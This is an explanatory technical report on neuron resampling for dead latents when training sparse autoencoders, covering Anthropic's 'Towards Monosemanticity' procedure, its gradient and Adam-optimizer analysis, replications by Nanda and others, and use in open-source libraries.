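# Neuron resampling for dead latents in Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity"

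## Why units of a sparse autoencoder stop firing

Neuron resampling is a technique for training sparse autoencoders, small neural networks used to study the inside of larger ones. During training, some hidden units of a sparse autoencoder stop responding to any input. Resampling resets the weights of these units to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, so the units can start learning again. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced the technique in a study of a small language model at the AI company Anthropic.

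### What a sparse autoencoder does

For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), every layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers called the layer's activations. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so each token yields 512 activations.

Such a vector is hard to interpret neuron by neuron because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in this model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, meaning its own combination of neurons. This can work if most features are absent from most inputs. Arabic script, for example, makes up only 0.13% of the model's training tokens. If this hypothesis is right, there are more feature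 directions to find than neurons, and only a few of them should be active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with one wide hidden layer. It takes in an activation vector and tries to rebuild it while using few hidden units. This report calls the hidden units latents; Bricken and colleagues call them autoencoder neurons or features. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of length $n$, the latents $\mathbf{f}$ and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ are

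$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d .$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of $W_e$), which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_d$), which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The SAE subtracts the bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ from the input and adds it back at the end. This bias starts at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors.

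Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big).$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latents' activations multiplied by $\lambda$. The paper's formula omits the factor $1/n$, but its text describes the error as a mean over vector elements and the penalty as a sum. Every decoder vector must have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

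The language model is a one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They then ran it on 40 million passages and kept the activations of 250 tokens from each, for a total of 10 billion vectors. Their smallest SAE has 512 latents, the same as the number of neurons, and their largest has 131,072, which is 256 times as many. They trained each SAE for 1 million steps on batches of 8,192 vectors, just over 8 billion in all, without repeating any. They used Adam as the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

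### Why a dead latent stays dead

A latent fires on an input when its pre-activation, the number that goes into the ReLU, is positive. For latent $i$, with encoder vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, encoder bias $b_i$ and decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, the pre-activation is

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+b_i .$$

Write $\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the residual, the part of the input that the SAE fails to reconstruct. On a single input, the gradients of the loss on the latent's own parameters are

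$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{w}_i}=g_i\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d),\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i}=g_i,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i}=-\frac{2}{n}f_i\,\mathbf{r},$$

where $g_i=\lambda-\frac{2}{n}\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ if $z_i$ is positive, and $g_i=0$ if $z_i$ is negative.

If $z_i$ is negative on every input, then $g_i$ and $f_i$ are zero everywhere and all three gradients vanish. This happens however poor the reconstruction is, and even if $\mathbf{d}_i$ points exactly along the residual. *A note on ghost grads*, which uses the same notation, gives the same explanation, but its formal condition for death leaves out the two biases. The condition should include them, because a latent with a good encoder vector can be dead if its own bias $b_i$ is too low.

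A latent that receives no gradient can still change in two minor ways. First, Adam updates weights using a running average of past gradients, so a newly dead latent keeps moving for some tens of steps before it stops. Second, all latents share the bias $\mathbf{b}_d$, which still receives gradient from the rest of the SAE, and any change in it shifts every pre-activation. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) tested the effect of this bias on artificial data in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations stayed dead for the whole run of 2 million steps when they froze the shared bias, but some slowly came back when they let it learn. Their SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest activations on each input instead of using an L1 penalty, but they also apply a ReLU, so the same argument applies. In the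 Anthropic setup, the shared bias starts near the center of the data and probably doesn't move far, so I don't expect it to revive many latents.

### How latents reach that state

In $g_i$, the penalty for firing, $\lambda$, opposes the benefit, $\frac{2}{n}\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, which measures how much of the residual the latent could still remove. When the penalty is larger, a gradient step lowers the latent's bias and turns its encoder vector away from the input.

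In the simplest case, an input has a component of size $a$ along $\mathbf{d}_i$ that no other latent covers. The loss is then smallest at $f_i = a - n\lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is less than $n\lambda/2$. With $n = 512$ neurons, the penalty reduces the activation by $256\lambda$, or sets it to zero if $a$ is smaller than that.

The sparsity penalty is meant to keep each latent inactive on most inputs, but a latent can stop firing entirely if it contributes too little to the reconstruction on every input. For example, its decoder vector may overlap slightly with several features that other latents reconstruct better. As those latents improve, the residual shrinks on the inputs where this latent fires, and the penalty pushes its pre-activation down on each of them. Once the pre-activation is below zero on every input, no gradient raises it again.

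Simon and colleagues saw the penalty do this in an SAE with no dead latents at the start. They trained it on activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 at four penalty strengths, and at the highest, $\lambda = 0.1$, about 80% of the latents died. (They also study deaths that precede training, which they trace to outliers in the activations.)

Bricken and colleagues link the number of deaths to several other choices:

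- a learning rate that is too high
- batches that are too small
- redundant data, meaning too many tokens from one passage or repeated passes over the same data
- too many training steps
- the choice of optimizer

"Towards Monosemanticity" gives no figures or mechanism for these effects, but the gradients suggest reasons for most of them. A high learning rate makes updates larger, and one large update can push a latent's pre-activation below zero on every input. A small batch averages the gradient over few inputs, so a few unrepresentative ones can change a latent's weights a lot. A large batch of near-duplicates is not much better. More training steps give latents more chances to die, and a dead latent has almost no way to recover.

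Later evidence on learning rates is inconsistent. Simon and colleagues write that on artificial data a high learning rate alone raises the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, even after they center the activations. But in their caption to the same experiment, they report that the share stays below 6% at every learning rate once the activations are centered.

The optimizer's role is clearer. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author as "Towards Monosemanticity", reports that Adam and RMSProp kept killing neurons in image classifiers where only the most active neurons fire. It attributes this to "stale momentum": the optimizer keeps updating silent neurons with an out-of-date average of their gradients, and it makes an outsized update when a neuron fires after a long silence. By a rough calculation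 with Adam's usual constants (0.9 and 0.999), the first step after a very long silence changes each weight by about three times the learning rate, compared with one times for a steady gradient. The steps that follow add up to about thirty times the learning rate, even if the neuron never fires again. That can be enough to permanently silence a latent that was barely active.

### What dead latents cost, and how to count them

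A dead latent still uses computing power, because the encoder has to compute its pre-activation on every input even though the result is negative. This takes 512 multiplications per input, or about 4 trillion over a full run of the Anthropic setup. The bigger problem is that dead latents limit how many features the SAE can represent. Simon and colleagues point out that an SAE with 32,000 latents, 70% of them dead, can represent at most 9,600 concepts. The surviving latents may then have to cover several concepts each, which brings back the superposition that the SAE was supposed to undo.

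Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how many inputs one checks. For resampling, Bricken and colleagues count a latent as dead if it fired on none of the activation vectors in the previous 12,500 training steps, about 102 million in total. They distinguish dead latents from ultralow-density latents, which fire on fewer than about one input in a million. In one of their SAEs, the distribution of firing rates in this second group peaks near one input in ten million. A latent that fires at that rate would fire about ten times in 102 million inputs, so it would almost certainly count as alive.

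*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, uses a shorter window, counting dead latents over 1 million samples. The same latent would have roughly a 90% chance of not firing in that window. In the benchmark's own SAEs, some latents counted as dead did fire occasionally. Death rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the windows match.

### Replacing unused dictionary elements

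The problem is older than SAEs. Dictionary learning, a branch of signal processing, aims to represent each signal as a combination of a few elements, called atoms, from a learned dictionary. K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, alternates between finding a sparse code for each signal and improving the atoms one by one, each based on only the signals that use it. An atom that no signal uses has no data to update it, much like a dead latent.

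If an atom is used too little relative to the number of atoms and signals, K-SVD replaces it with the signal that the dictionary represents worst, scaled to length 1. When two atoms become nearly identical, it replaces one of them in the same way.

In *The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning*, Irofti measured how much replacement rules help. He used 2,048 image patches of 8 × 8 pixels and averaged ten runs of each method. Unused atoms that were not replaced never came back into use. The table gives K-SVD's final reconstruction error.

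| Replacement for unused atoms | 128 atoms | 512 atoms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0294 | 0.0257 |
| Random atom | 0.0267 | 0.0177 |
| Worst-represented signal | 0.0191 | 0.0123 |

Random replacement reduces the error, and replacement with the worst-represented signal reduces it more, by about half in the larger dictionary. This result does not hold for every algorithm. With the NSGK algorithm and 512 atoms, inserting the worst-represented signal as soon as an unused atom was found raised the error slightly, from 0.0168 to 0.0180, while waiting until the end of each round of updates lowered it to 0.0121.

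Replacing an unused unit is more complicated in an SAE than in K-SVD. K-SVD searches for new codes in every round, so it uses a new atom as soon as the atom fits some signal. In an SAE, the encoder determines which latents fire, so a new decoder vector has no effect until the latent also has an encoder vector and bias that let it fire.

Earlier work on neural networks mostly tried to prevent dead units rather than replace them. The continual-learning paper by Bricken and colleagues reviews several such methods. Some initialize units on or near the data, some favor inactive units in the competition to fire, and some add a loss term that encourages the network to use more of its units. The paper's own method lets every neuron fire at first, then gradually allows fewer to fire.

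In an online discussion of speeding up SAE training by initializing the weights from data, a commenter also suggested restarting dead latents from the data points that the SAE currently reconstructs worst. The researcher behind the initialization work liked the idea, but suspected that such points contain rare features and proposed extracting those features first. The commenter also worried that if many latents were restarted at once, the worst points might all contain the same feature, and mentioned clustering the points and sampling across the clusters as one option.

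## The resampling procedure of October 2023, step by step

Bricken and colleagues give each dead latent a new decoder vector, encoder vector and bias, and they also reset what the optimizer has stored about the old ones. The procedure has six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, list the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps. These count as dead.
2. Run the SAE on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs and record its loss on each.
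3. Give each of these inputs a probability proportional to its squared loss.
4. For every dead latent, draw one input using these probabilities. Scale it to length 1 and make it the new decoder vector.
5. Point the encoder vector in the same direction, with 0.2 times the average encoder length of the alive latents. Set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's stored values for every weight and bias that changed.

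### Which latents the checks catch

The 12,500-step window covers 102.4 million activation vectors, which is long enough for most ultralow-density latents to fire at least once. They therefore count as alive, and resampling does not reset them, even though almost none of them are interpretable. With a shorter window, many of them would count as dead. The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a later method that counts a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without firing. A latent that fires on one input in ten million has about an 82% chance of not firing in that span.

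The window covers only the second half of the gap between checks, so a latent reset at step 25,000 has until step 37,500 to settle before the next window opens. However, a dead latent can go undetected for a long time. If a latent fires for the last time just after step 12,500, it passes the check at step 25,000 and stays dead until step 50,000, after almost 37,500 steps, or about 307 million inputs, without firing.

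The checks end at step 100,000 of 1 million. The last window opens at step 87,500, so any latent that dies after that stays dead for the rest of training. Bricken and colleagues don't explain why they stop so early. A plausible reason is that each round of resets disturbs the SAE, and a long period without resets lets it recover.

The procedure can reset the same latent up to four times. Bricken and colleagues suggest a link to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks train well because a few of their many random starting weights happen to be good. Each reset gives a latent another chance at good starting weights.

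### Drawing the inputs

The 819,200 inputs in the loss sample equal 100 training batches. The four checks together add 400 batches to a run of 1 million, so they add negligible compute. A sample of this size should contain about 1,000 tokens of Arabic script, but a feature that occurs in one token per million will be absent from about 44% of such samples.

If $L_j$ is the loss on input $j$, the probability of drawing that input is

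$$p_j=\frac{L_j^2}{\sum_k L_k^2}.$$

Suppose the sample contained four inputs, with losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The squared losses add up to 30, so the probabilities are 1/30, 4/30, 9/30 and 16/30. The table compares these with those from two simpler rules.

| Loss | Squared loss (the Anthropic rule) | Loss without squaring | Always the worst input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.3% | 10% | 0% |
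| 2 | 13.3% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 53.3% | 40% | 100% |

Bricken and colleagues favor high-loss inputs so that the new latents fit the data that the SAE handles worst. The gradients in the previous section show why this should help a latent survive. Firing lowers the total loss only if the residual has a large enough component along the latent's decoder vector. A random direction in 512 dimensions typically captures only about 4% of the residual's length, so a latent that starts there barely reduces the reconstruction error when it fires but still incurs the full L1 penalty. The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* similarly describes the ultralow-density latents as ones that the L1 penalty killed before they found a useful direction.

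Always picking the input with the highest loss would give every dead latent at a given check the same weights. These latents would then fire identically and receive identical gradients, so training could never separate them. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) always takes the input with the largest residual in the batch, but it restricts each latent to certain coordinates, so latents that start from the same input can still differ. The input with the highest loss may also be an outlier that has little in common with other data.

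The k-means++ clustering method also has to weight its random choices. It picks starting points with probabilities proportional to their squared distance from the nearest starting point already chosen. Higher powers of the distance are better at finding new clusters but make the method more sensitive to outliers. Anthropic's rule squares the loss, so if the loss is mainly squared reconstruction error, the weight is the fourth power of the residual's length. Doubling that length makes an input 16 times as likely to be picked.

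As a side effect, the procedure is more likely to select long activation vectors. Suppose the SAE misses the same fraction of two inputs, but one input is twice as long. The longer input has twice the residual, so it too is 16 times as likely to become a new latent.

### The new weights

For a drawn input $\mathbf{x}$, and an average encoder length $\bar{w}$ among the alive latents, the new weights are

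$$\mathbf{d}_i=\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert},\qquad \mathbf{w}_i=0.2\,\bar{w}\,\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert},\qquad b_i=0.$$

Setting the bias to zero would not be enough, because the old encoder vector can keep a latent inactive by itself. In the February update, Anthropic reports that ultralow-density latents put almost all their encoder weight on neurons that are only weakly active across the dataset. Since the SAE subtracts $\mathbf{b}_d$ from every input, these neurons' inputs to the encoder are nearly constant, and the weights on them act as an extra negative bias.

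Suppose, for illustration, that the alive latents have an average encoder length of 1.5 and that $\mathbf{b}_d$ is zero. The factor 0.2 then gives the new encoder vector a length of 0.3. If the drawn input has length 2, the latent fires on it at $0.3\times 2=0.6$ and adds a vector of length 0.6 in the input's direction, or 30% of the input. Without the factor, the latent would fire at 3 and add 150% of the input.

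A weak start is safer because the other latents already reconstruct part of the input. Firing at strength $a$ changes the squared error by

$$a^2-2a\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i),$$

so it reduces the error only if the residual's component along $\mathbf{d}_i$ is greater than $a/2$. In the example, this threshold is 0.3, compared with 1.5 for an encoder of full length. On an input where the residual has no component along $\mathbf{d}_i$, the latent adds an error of $a^2$. Making the encoder a fifth as long reduces that damage to a twenty-fifth. This fits the reason that Bricken and colleagues give, which is to limit interference with the rest of the network.

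The new decoder vector points along the whole input, including the parts that other latents already cover. Training then has to turn the vector toward the residual, which happens whenever the latent fires. A variant in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) starts from the residual instead. It draws inputs with equal probability, uses an encoder length of 0.1 and also sets the bias to zero.

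Bricken and colleagues write that resetting the encoder length and bias ensures that a new latent fires only weakly, and on inputs similar to the input it was made from. The short encoder vector keeps the activations small, but a zero bias doesn't limit them to similar inputs, because the latent fires on any input for which $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)$ is positive. In the example, an input of length 2 with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the drawn input still activates the latent at 0.06. A bias of −0.3 would stop the latent from firing on any input of that length with a similarity below 0.5, while still letting it fire at 0.3 on the drawn input. However, the latent would be more likely to die again.

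A new latent probably activates on many inputs. $\mathbf{b}_d$ starts at the geometric median of the data, and the unit vectors pointing from there to the data points add up to zero. The new encoder vector's cosine similarities with the centered inputs therefore average zero whatever its direction, with the positive ones balancing the negative ones. As long as $\mathbf{b}_d$ stays near its starting point, a new latent could easily fire on a large fraction of all inputs. By contrast, the features that Bricken and colleagues found typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million.

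Many faint activations can add up to a large error. Suppose 1,000 new latents each fire at 0.05 on the same input. If their decoder vectors were at right angles, their combined contribution would have a length of 1.6. But Bricken and colleagues collected the model's activations after a ReLU, so no input has negative entries, and decoder vectors copied from such inputs can't cancel each other. With a cosine similarity of 0.3 between each pair, the combined vector has a length of about 27.

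This may be one source of the loss spikes that Bricken and colleagues saw with resampling. It also fits *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a replication on a different one-layer model, in which L0 rose sharply but briefly after each resampling.

### What the Adam reset does

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and one of the squared gradient, $v$. At step $t$ it changes the weight by

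$$-\alpha\,\frac{m/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v/(1-\beta_2^t)}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages fade. (This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at the beginning of training, and the terms with $t$ correct for this.

Bricken and colleagues do not report their values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ or any measurements of the reset, but a rough calculation is possible using the defaults that Kingma and Ba (2014) recommend in *Adam*, 0.9 and 0.999. A later SAE recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses the same values.

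With these values, the reset has almost nothing to erase. A latent that has not fired for 12,500 steps has had zero gradients throughout, so its $m$ is effectively zero and its $v$ has shrunk to $0.999^{12{,}500}$, or about 4 millionths, of its old value. The first new gradient adds a thousandth of its square to $v$, about 270 times the old remainder if the old and new gradients are similar in size. The remainder would matter only if the old gradients were more than ten times as large as the new ones.

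The step counter $t$ has a much larger effect. Kingma and Ba's algorithm uses a single counter for all weights, and by step 25,000 the correction terms have practically vanished. If the reset sets $m$ and $v$ to zero but leaves the counter alone, the first update is as large as the one after a very long silence, namely

$$\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}=\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.001}}\approx 3.2$$

times the learning rate. If the gradient stays constant, the updates keep growing until about the twelfth step, when they reach 6.6 times the learning rate. They are still 1.3 times the learning rate after 1,000 steps. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, describe the same overshoot in reinforcement learning, where gradients can grow suddenly when the training target changes.

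These updates are large compared with the new encoder weights. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* gives Anthropic's learning rate as 0.001. In the example above, the encoder vector has length 0.3 and 512 entries, so a typical entry is about 0.013. The first update changes it by 0.0032, about a quarter of its size. Twelve updates in the same direction add up to 0.068, about five times its size. Real gradients vary between batches, so the actual change would be smaller, but Adam could still cancel the effect of the small initial weights within a few dozen steps. The replication lowers the learning rate to a tenth after each resampling and restores it over 1,000 steps, which should offset much of this effect.

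Resetting the counter as well is not clearly better or worse than leaving it alone. It would bring the first update for the new latents down to exactly the learning rate. But if all latents share the counter, it would also shrink the updates for the alive ones. Their averages are already at full size, so the correction would reduce their first update to about a third of normal, and later ones to about a sixth, before they recovered.

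The size of the first update after a reset also depends on $\beta_1$. Some later SAEs set it to 0 to reduce the number of dead latents (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). With that setting, the first update is about 32 times the learning rate if the reset leaves the counter unchanged.

### What the description leaves open

Step 4 does not specify whether "input" means the raw activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ or the centered vector $\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d$, which the encoder receives. With the centered vector, the new latent always fires on the input it came from. With the raw vector, it fires on that input only if the input is longer than the component of $\mathbf{b}_d$ in the input's direction. For example, if the input has length 2 and that component is 2.5, an encoder vector of length 0.3 gives a pre-activation of −0.15, so the latent does not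 fire. This is probably rare, since the draw favors long inputs. Centering also gives the decoder vectors some negative entries, so they can partly cancel when many latents fire at once.

It is also unclear whether the loss in steps 2 and 3 includes the L1 penalty. Suppose one input has a reconstruction error of 1 and a penalty of 3, and another has an error of 3 and a penalty of 1. The second is nine times as likely to be drawn if the loss is reconstruction error alone, but the two are equally likely if it is the total loss. Elsewhere, Bricken and colleagues say that they reset latents to match data the SAE does not represent well, which suggests that they mean the reconstruction error. The total loss would also favor inputs that the SAE already reconstructs well using many strongly active latents, where a new latent is less needed.

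The description also does not rule out two dead latents drawing the same input, since its wording suggests a separate draw for each latent. Repeats would be uncommon. With 1,000 dead latents and equal probabilities for all 819,200 inputs, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.6, though unequal losses raise it. Each matching pair would stay identical while both latents remained alive.

Drawing inputs without repeats would prevent exact copies, but several badly reconstructed inputs may still share one feature, a problem raised in the online discussion of restarting latents. In k-means++, each new starting point lowers the probability of picking another one nearby. The Anthropic procedure computes the losses only once per check, so the probabilities stay the same even after latents have started from similar inputs.

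## Reported results, replications and use in open-source code

### What Bricken and colleagues report

Bricken and colleagues report that resampling works better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights from the Kaiming uniform distribution, PyTorch's default for new layers. Resampling produces more latents that are likely to be interpretable and lowers the total loss, but the paper doesn't give the size of either improvement.

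They counted every latent outside the ultralow-density cluster as likely interpretable, without inspecting each one, because almost all the latents above the cluster made sense to them and almost none of those inside it did. They describe this link between density and interpretability as anecdotal.

A random reset plausibly works less well than resampling, because it draws the encoder and decoder vectors independently. The latent then fires on inputs that its decoder vector does little to reconstruct. Resampling points both vectors in the same direction.

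The method also has drawbacks. It causes sudden loss spikes, and training diverges if the resets are too frequent, though Bricken and colleagues don't give a threshold. This may be because the SAE needs time to recover from each round. If the next round comes too early, the recently reset latents are still inflating the losses that determine which inputs get drawn.

Bricken and colleagues say they have no rigorous ablations, meaning experiments that remove one component at a time. Because they introduced their changes at different stages of the project and the changes can interact, they offer intuition and anecdotal evidence for each one. They roughly rank resampling third in importance among the architectural changes, after the shared bias and separate encoder and decoder weights.

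The most detailed figures are for A/1, the SAE that "Towards Monosemanticity" analyzes most closely. Of its 4,096 latents, 168 (4.1%) did not fire on any of 100 million examples, and another 292 (7.1%) were ultralow-density. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups from their analyses, which left 3,636 latents.

These figures don't measure the effect of resampling, because the paper gives no dead fraction for a matching run without it. They also describe the SAE as it was 900,000 steps after the last reset, so some of the 168 may have died long after resampling ended. The sample of 100 million examples is about as long as the window that the resampling checks use, so most of these latents would probably have qualified for another reset if the checks had continued.

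Results were worse for wider SAEs. In February 2024, Anthropic wrote that most latents in its very wide SAEs had ended up in the ultralow-density cluster. Resampling could do little about this because it resets only latents that have stopped firing completely.

*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, the December 2023 replication on another one-layer model, provides some independent support for resampling. It found that a learning-rate warm-up, which starts training with small updates, helped but was less crucial than Anthropic's resampling. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, adding warm-ups at the start and after each reset further improved how well the language model predicted text from the reconstructed activations.

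### A replication with random resets

Bricken and colleagues invited Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, to comment on their paper. He replicated the main result and described this in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). Like Anthropic's language model, his had one layer, but it had 2,048 neurons and used the GELU activation function, a smoother alternative to ReLU. He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

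Nanda changed the reset rule in two ways. He reset every latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, because he had few truly dead latents and those that fired very rarely seemed uninterpretable. He also gave these latents new random weights. He reset them every 120 million tokens, or about every 29,000 training steps.

The finished SAE had no dead latents, but about 60% of its latents formed a separate cluster with low activation frequencies. The SAE recovered 92% of the layer's benefit to the language model with these latents and still recovered 91% without them.

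| | A/1 | Nanda's SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latents | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Training inputs | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| New weights | From badly reconstructed inputs | Random |
| Dead latents | 4.1% | None |
| Low-frequency cluster | 7.1% | About 60% |
| Cutoff for the cluster | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Other latents | 88.8% | About 40% |

The two cluster figures use very different cutoffs. By the end of training, most latents in Nanda's cluster fired on between 3 and 10 tokens in 100,000, too often to count as ultralow-density by Anthropic's definition. Their firing rates began to rise late in training, after about 1.6 billion tokens, and eventually passed the reset threshold, so his code stopped resetting these latents. Like Anthropic's cluster, though, Nanda's forms a separate peak in the distribution of firing rates and consists mostly of uninterpretable latents.

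Nanda suggests that his simpler reset may explain why his cluster is so much larger, but the setups also differ in the language model, the number of latents and the amount of data. His code had a bug that let the decoder vectors drift from length 1, which he says may have affected his results.

A later experiment makes the reset alone a less likely explanation. When Nanda used the same settings on a two-layer model, he got some truly dead latents but fairly few low-frequency ones. This time he trained on the layer's output instead of its neuron activations, which may also have made a difference.

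### The ultralow-density cluster

Nanda noticed that the latents in his cluster had nearly the same encoder vector. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the cluster's average was above 0.95, and 95% of them fired together on one input. Their decoder vectors did not share a direction. A second SAE, trained from a different random seed, produced almost the same shared encoder direction. When he forced the weights to be orthogonal to it, a new cluster formed around another direction.

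According to the explanation Anthropic published in February 2024, some latents never find a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a latent fires, the gradient pushes its activation down, so it ends up relying on the weakly active neurons described in the previous section.

The gradients from the first section show why the latents would end up with the same direction. Split the centered input into a constant part $\mathbf{c}$ and a part $\mathbf{v}$ that varies between inputs. With plain gradient descent and learning rate $\eta$, each step changes the encoder vector by

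$$\Delta\mathbf{w}_i=-\eta\,g_i\,(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{v}).$$

While the penalty outweighs the benefit of firing, $g_i$ is positive. Over many steps, the varying parts partly cancel, but the constant parts add up. This gives the encoder vector a component $-s\,\mathbf{c}$, with $s > 0$, which lowers every pre-activation by about $s\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2$.

The constant part depends on the language model's activations and the shared bias, so it is the same for every latent in the SAE and should be similar in a second SAE trained on the same model. But nothing makes the decoder vectors share a direction, and Anthropic found that those in Nanda's cluster were indistinguishable from random ones.

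Useful latents put similar weights on the weakly active neurons, but they also put large weights on other neurons. Anthropic confirmed some implications of this account on larger models, though it presents the work as preliminary.

A commenter on Nanda's post proposed a related idea, that these latents are still in the process of dying. Their encoder vectors would converge on whatever direction makes them fire least. There may be several such directions, which would explain why a new cluster formed when Nanda blocked the first. But the commenter also expected the latents to become steadily rarer, and in Nanda's run they became more frequent late in training.

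A count of dead latents can be misleading, because a reset latent stops counting as dead as soon as it fires once, even if it never becomes useful. Only about 40% of the latents in Nanda's SAE lie outside the low-frequency cluster, compared with 89% in A/1, yet Nanda's SAE does better on this count because it has no dead latents.

The number of dead latents can also rise without any real loss. Bricken and colleagues found that longer training kills more of the ultralow-density latents, which were contributing almost nothing anyway, so they prefer to count the latents in the higher-density group. In runs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty, the two groups can overlap in firing rate. Also considering each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors makes the higher-density group clearly separable again.

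### Resampling in open-source libraries

In December 2023, Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released dictionary_learning, a library for training SAEs that included Anthropic's resampling procedure. Unlike the original setup, theirs drew training data from a buffer refilled during training, since they couldn't store activations for the whole dataset. They also added a short learning-rate warm-up because Adam was killing too many latents in the first few steps.

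The library was released with two sets of SAEs for the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The SAEs were trained on about 800 million tokens.

| | Smaller SAEs | Larger SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latents | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| L1 penalty | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Alive latents, by layer | 59% to nearly 100% | 12% to 23% |
| L0, by layer | 10 to 235 | 3 to 44 |

Resampling didn't keep most latents alive in the larger SAEs. Marks and Mueller think the L1 penalty was too strong. The larger SAEs still seemed to them to have more interpretable latents than the smaller ones, though they found this hard to judge.

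The smaller SAEs had a different problem, which was that too many latents fired on each input in the later layers. Marks and Mueller guessed, with very low confidence, that the timing of the resampling caused this. They resampled every 30,000 steps, including at step 90,000 of 100,000, and new latents tended to fire very often at first. The latents resampled last had only 10,000 steps to become selective, compared with 900,000 in the Anthropic setup. The guess fits the geometry in the previous section, where a new latent with a bias of zero can fire on a large fraction of all inputs.

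Marks also deleted the 2,041 latents in the layer-3 SAE that fired on more than 3.8% of inputs. This reduced L0 from 175 to just under 40, and the share of the language model's performance that the SAE recovered fell from 90% to 78%. These latents therefore contributed substantially to the reconstruction, whether or not they were interpretable. The experiment doesn't show whether they came from the last reset.

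The library later added support for ghost grads, an alternative to resampling that the next section covers. Joseph Bloom's SAE training code, the predecessor of the SAELens library, also offered both methods. The run logs in *Jbloom's workspace* include settings for the scale of reinitialized latents, the number of batches for resampling, and whether to use ghost grads.

The SAELens guide *training saes*, by Decode Research, lists a setting that raises the L1 penalty gradually at the start of training. This gives latents some time to learn useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength, so it could prevent some deaths that resampling would otherwise repair.

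The AI Safety Foundation's *Sparse Autoencoder* library follows "Towards Monosemanticity" by default and includes a resampler to reduce the number of dead latents. The library is modular, so users can replace the resampler and other components with their own.

### Reset rules in papers from 2026

Several papers from 2026 still use resampling, but with different rules. They apply it to TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input and need no L1 penalty. A latent in such an SAE can still die if it never ranks among the top $k$. The table compares two of these rules with the original.

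| | Bricken and colleagues | *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* | *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of new latents | Inputs drawn by squared loss | Residuals of random inputs | Largest residual in the batch |
| Length of new encoder vector | 0.2 times the alive average | 0.1 | 1 |
| Steps between resets | 25,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Resets stop | After 10% of training | After 80% of training | While over 80% of latents are dead |

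The length of a new latent's encoder vector matters more in a TopK SAE than in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. With a short encoder vector, the latent still fires weakly in the ReLU SAE, but it may not fire at all in the TopK SAE, where only the k latents with the largest pre-activations fire.

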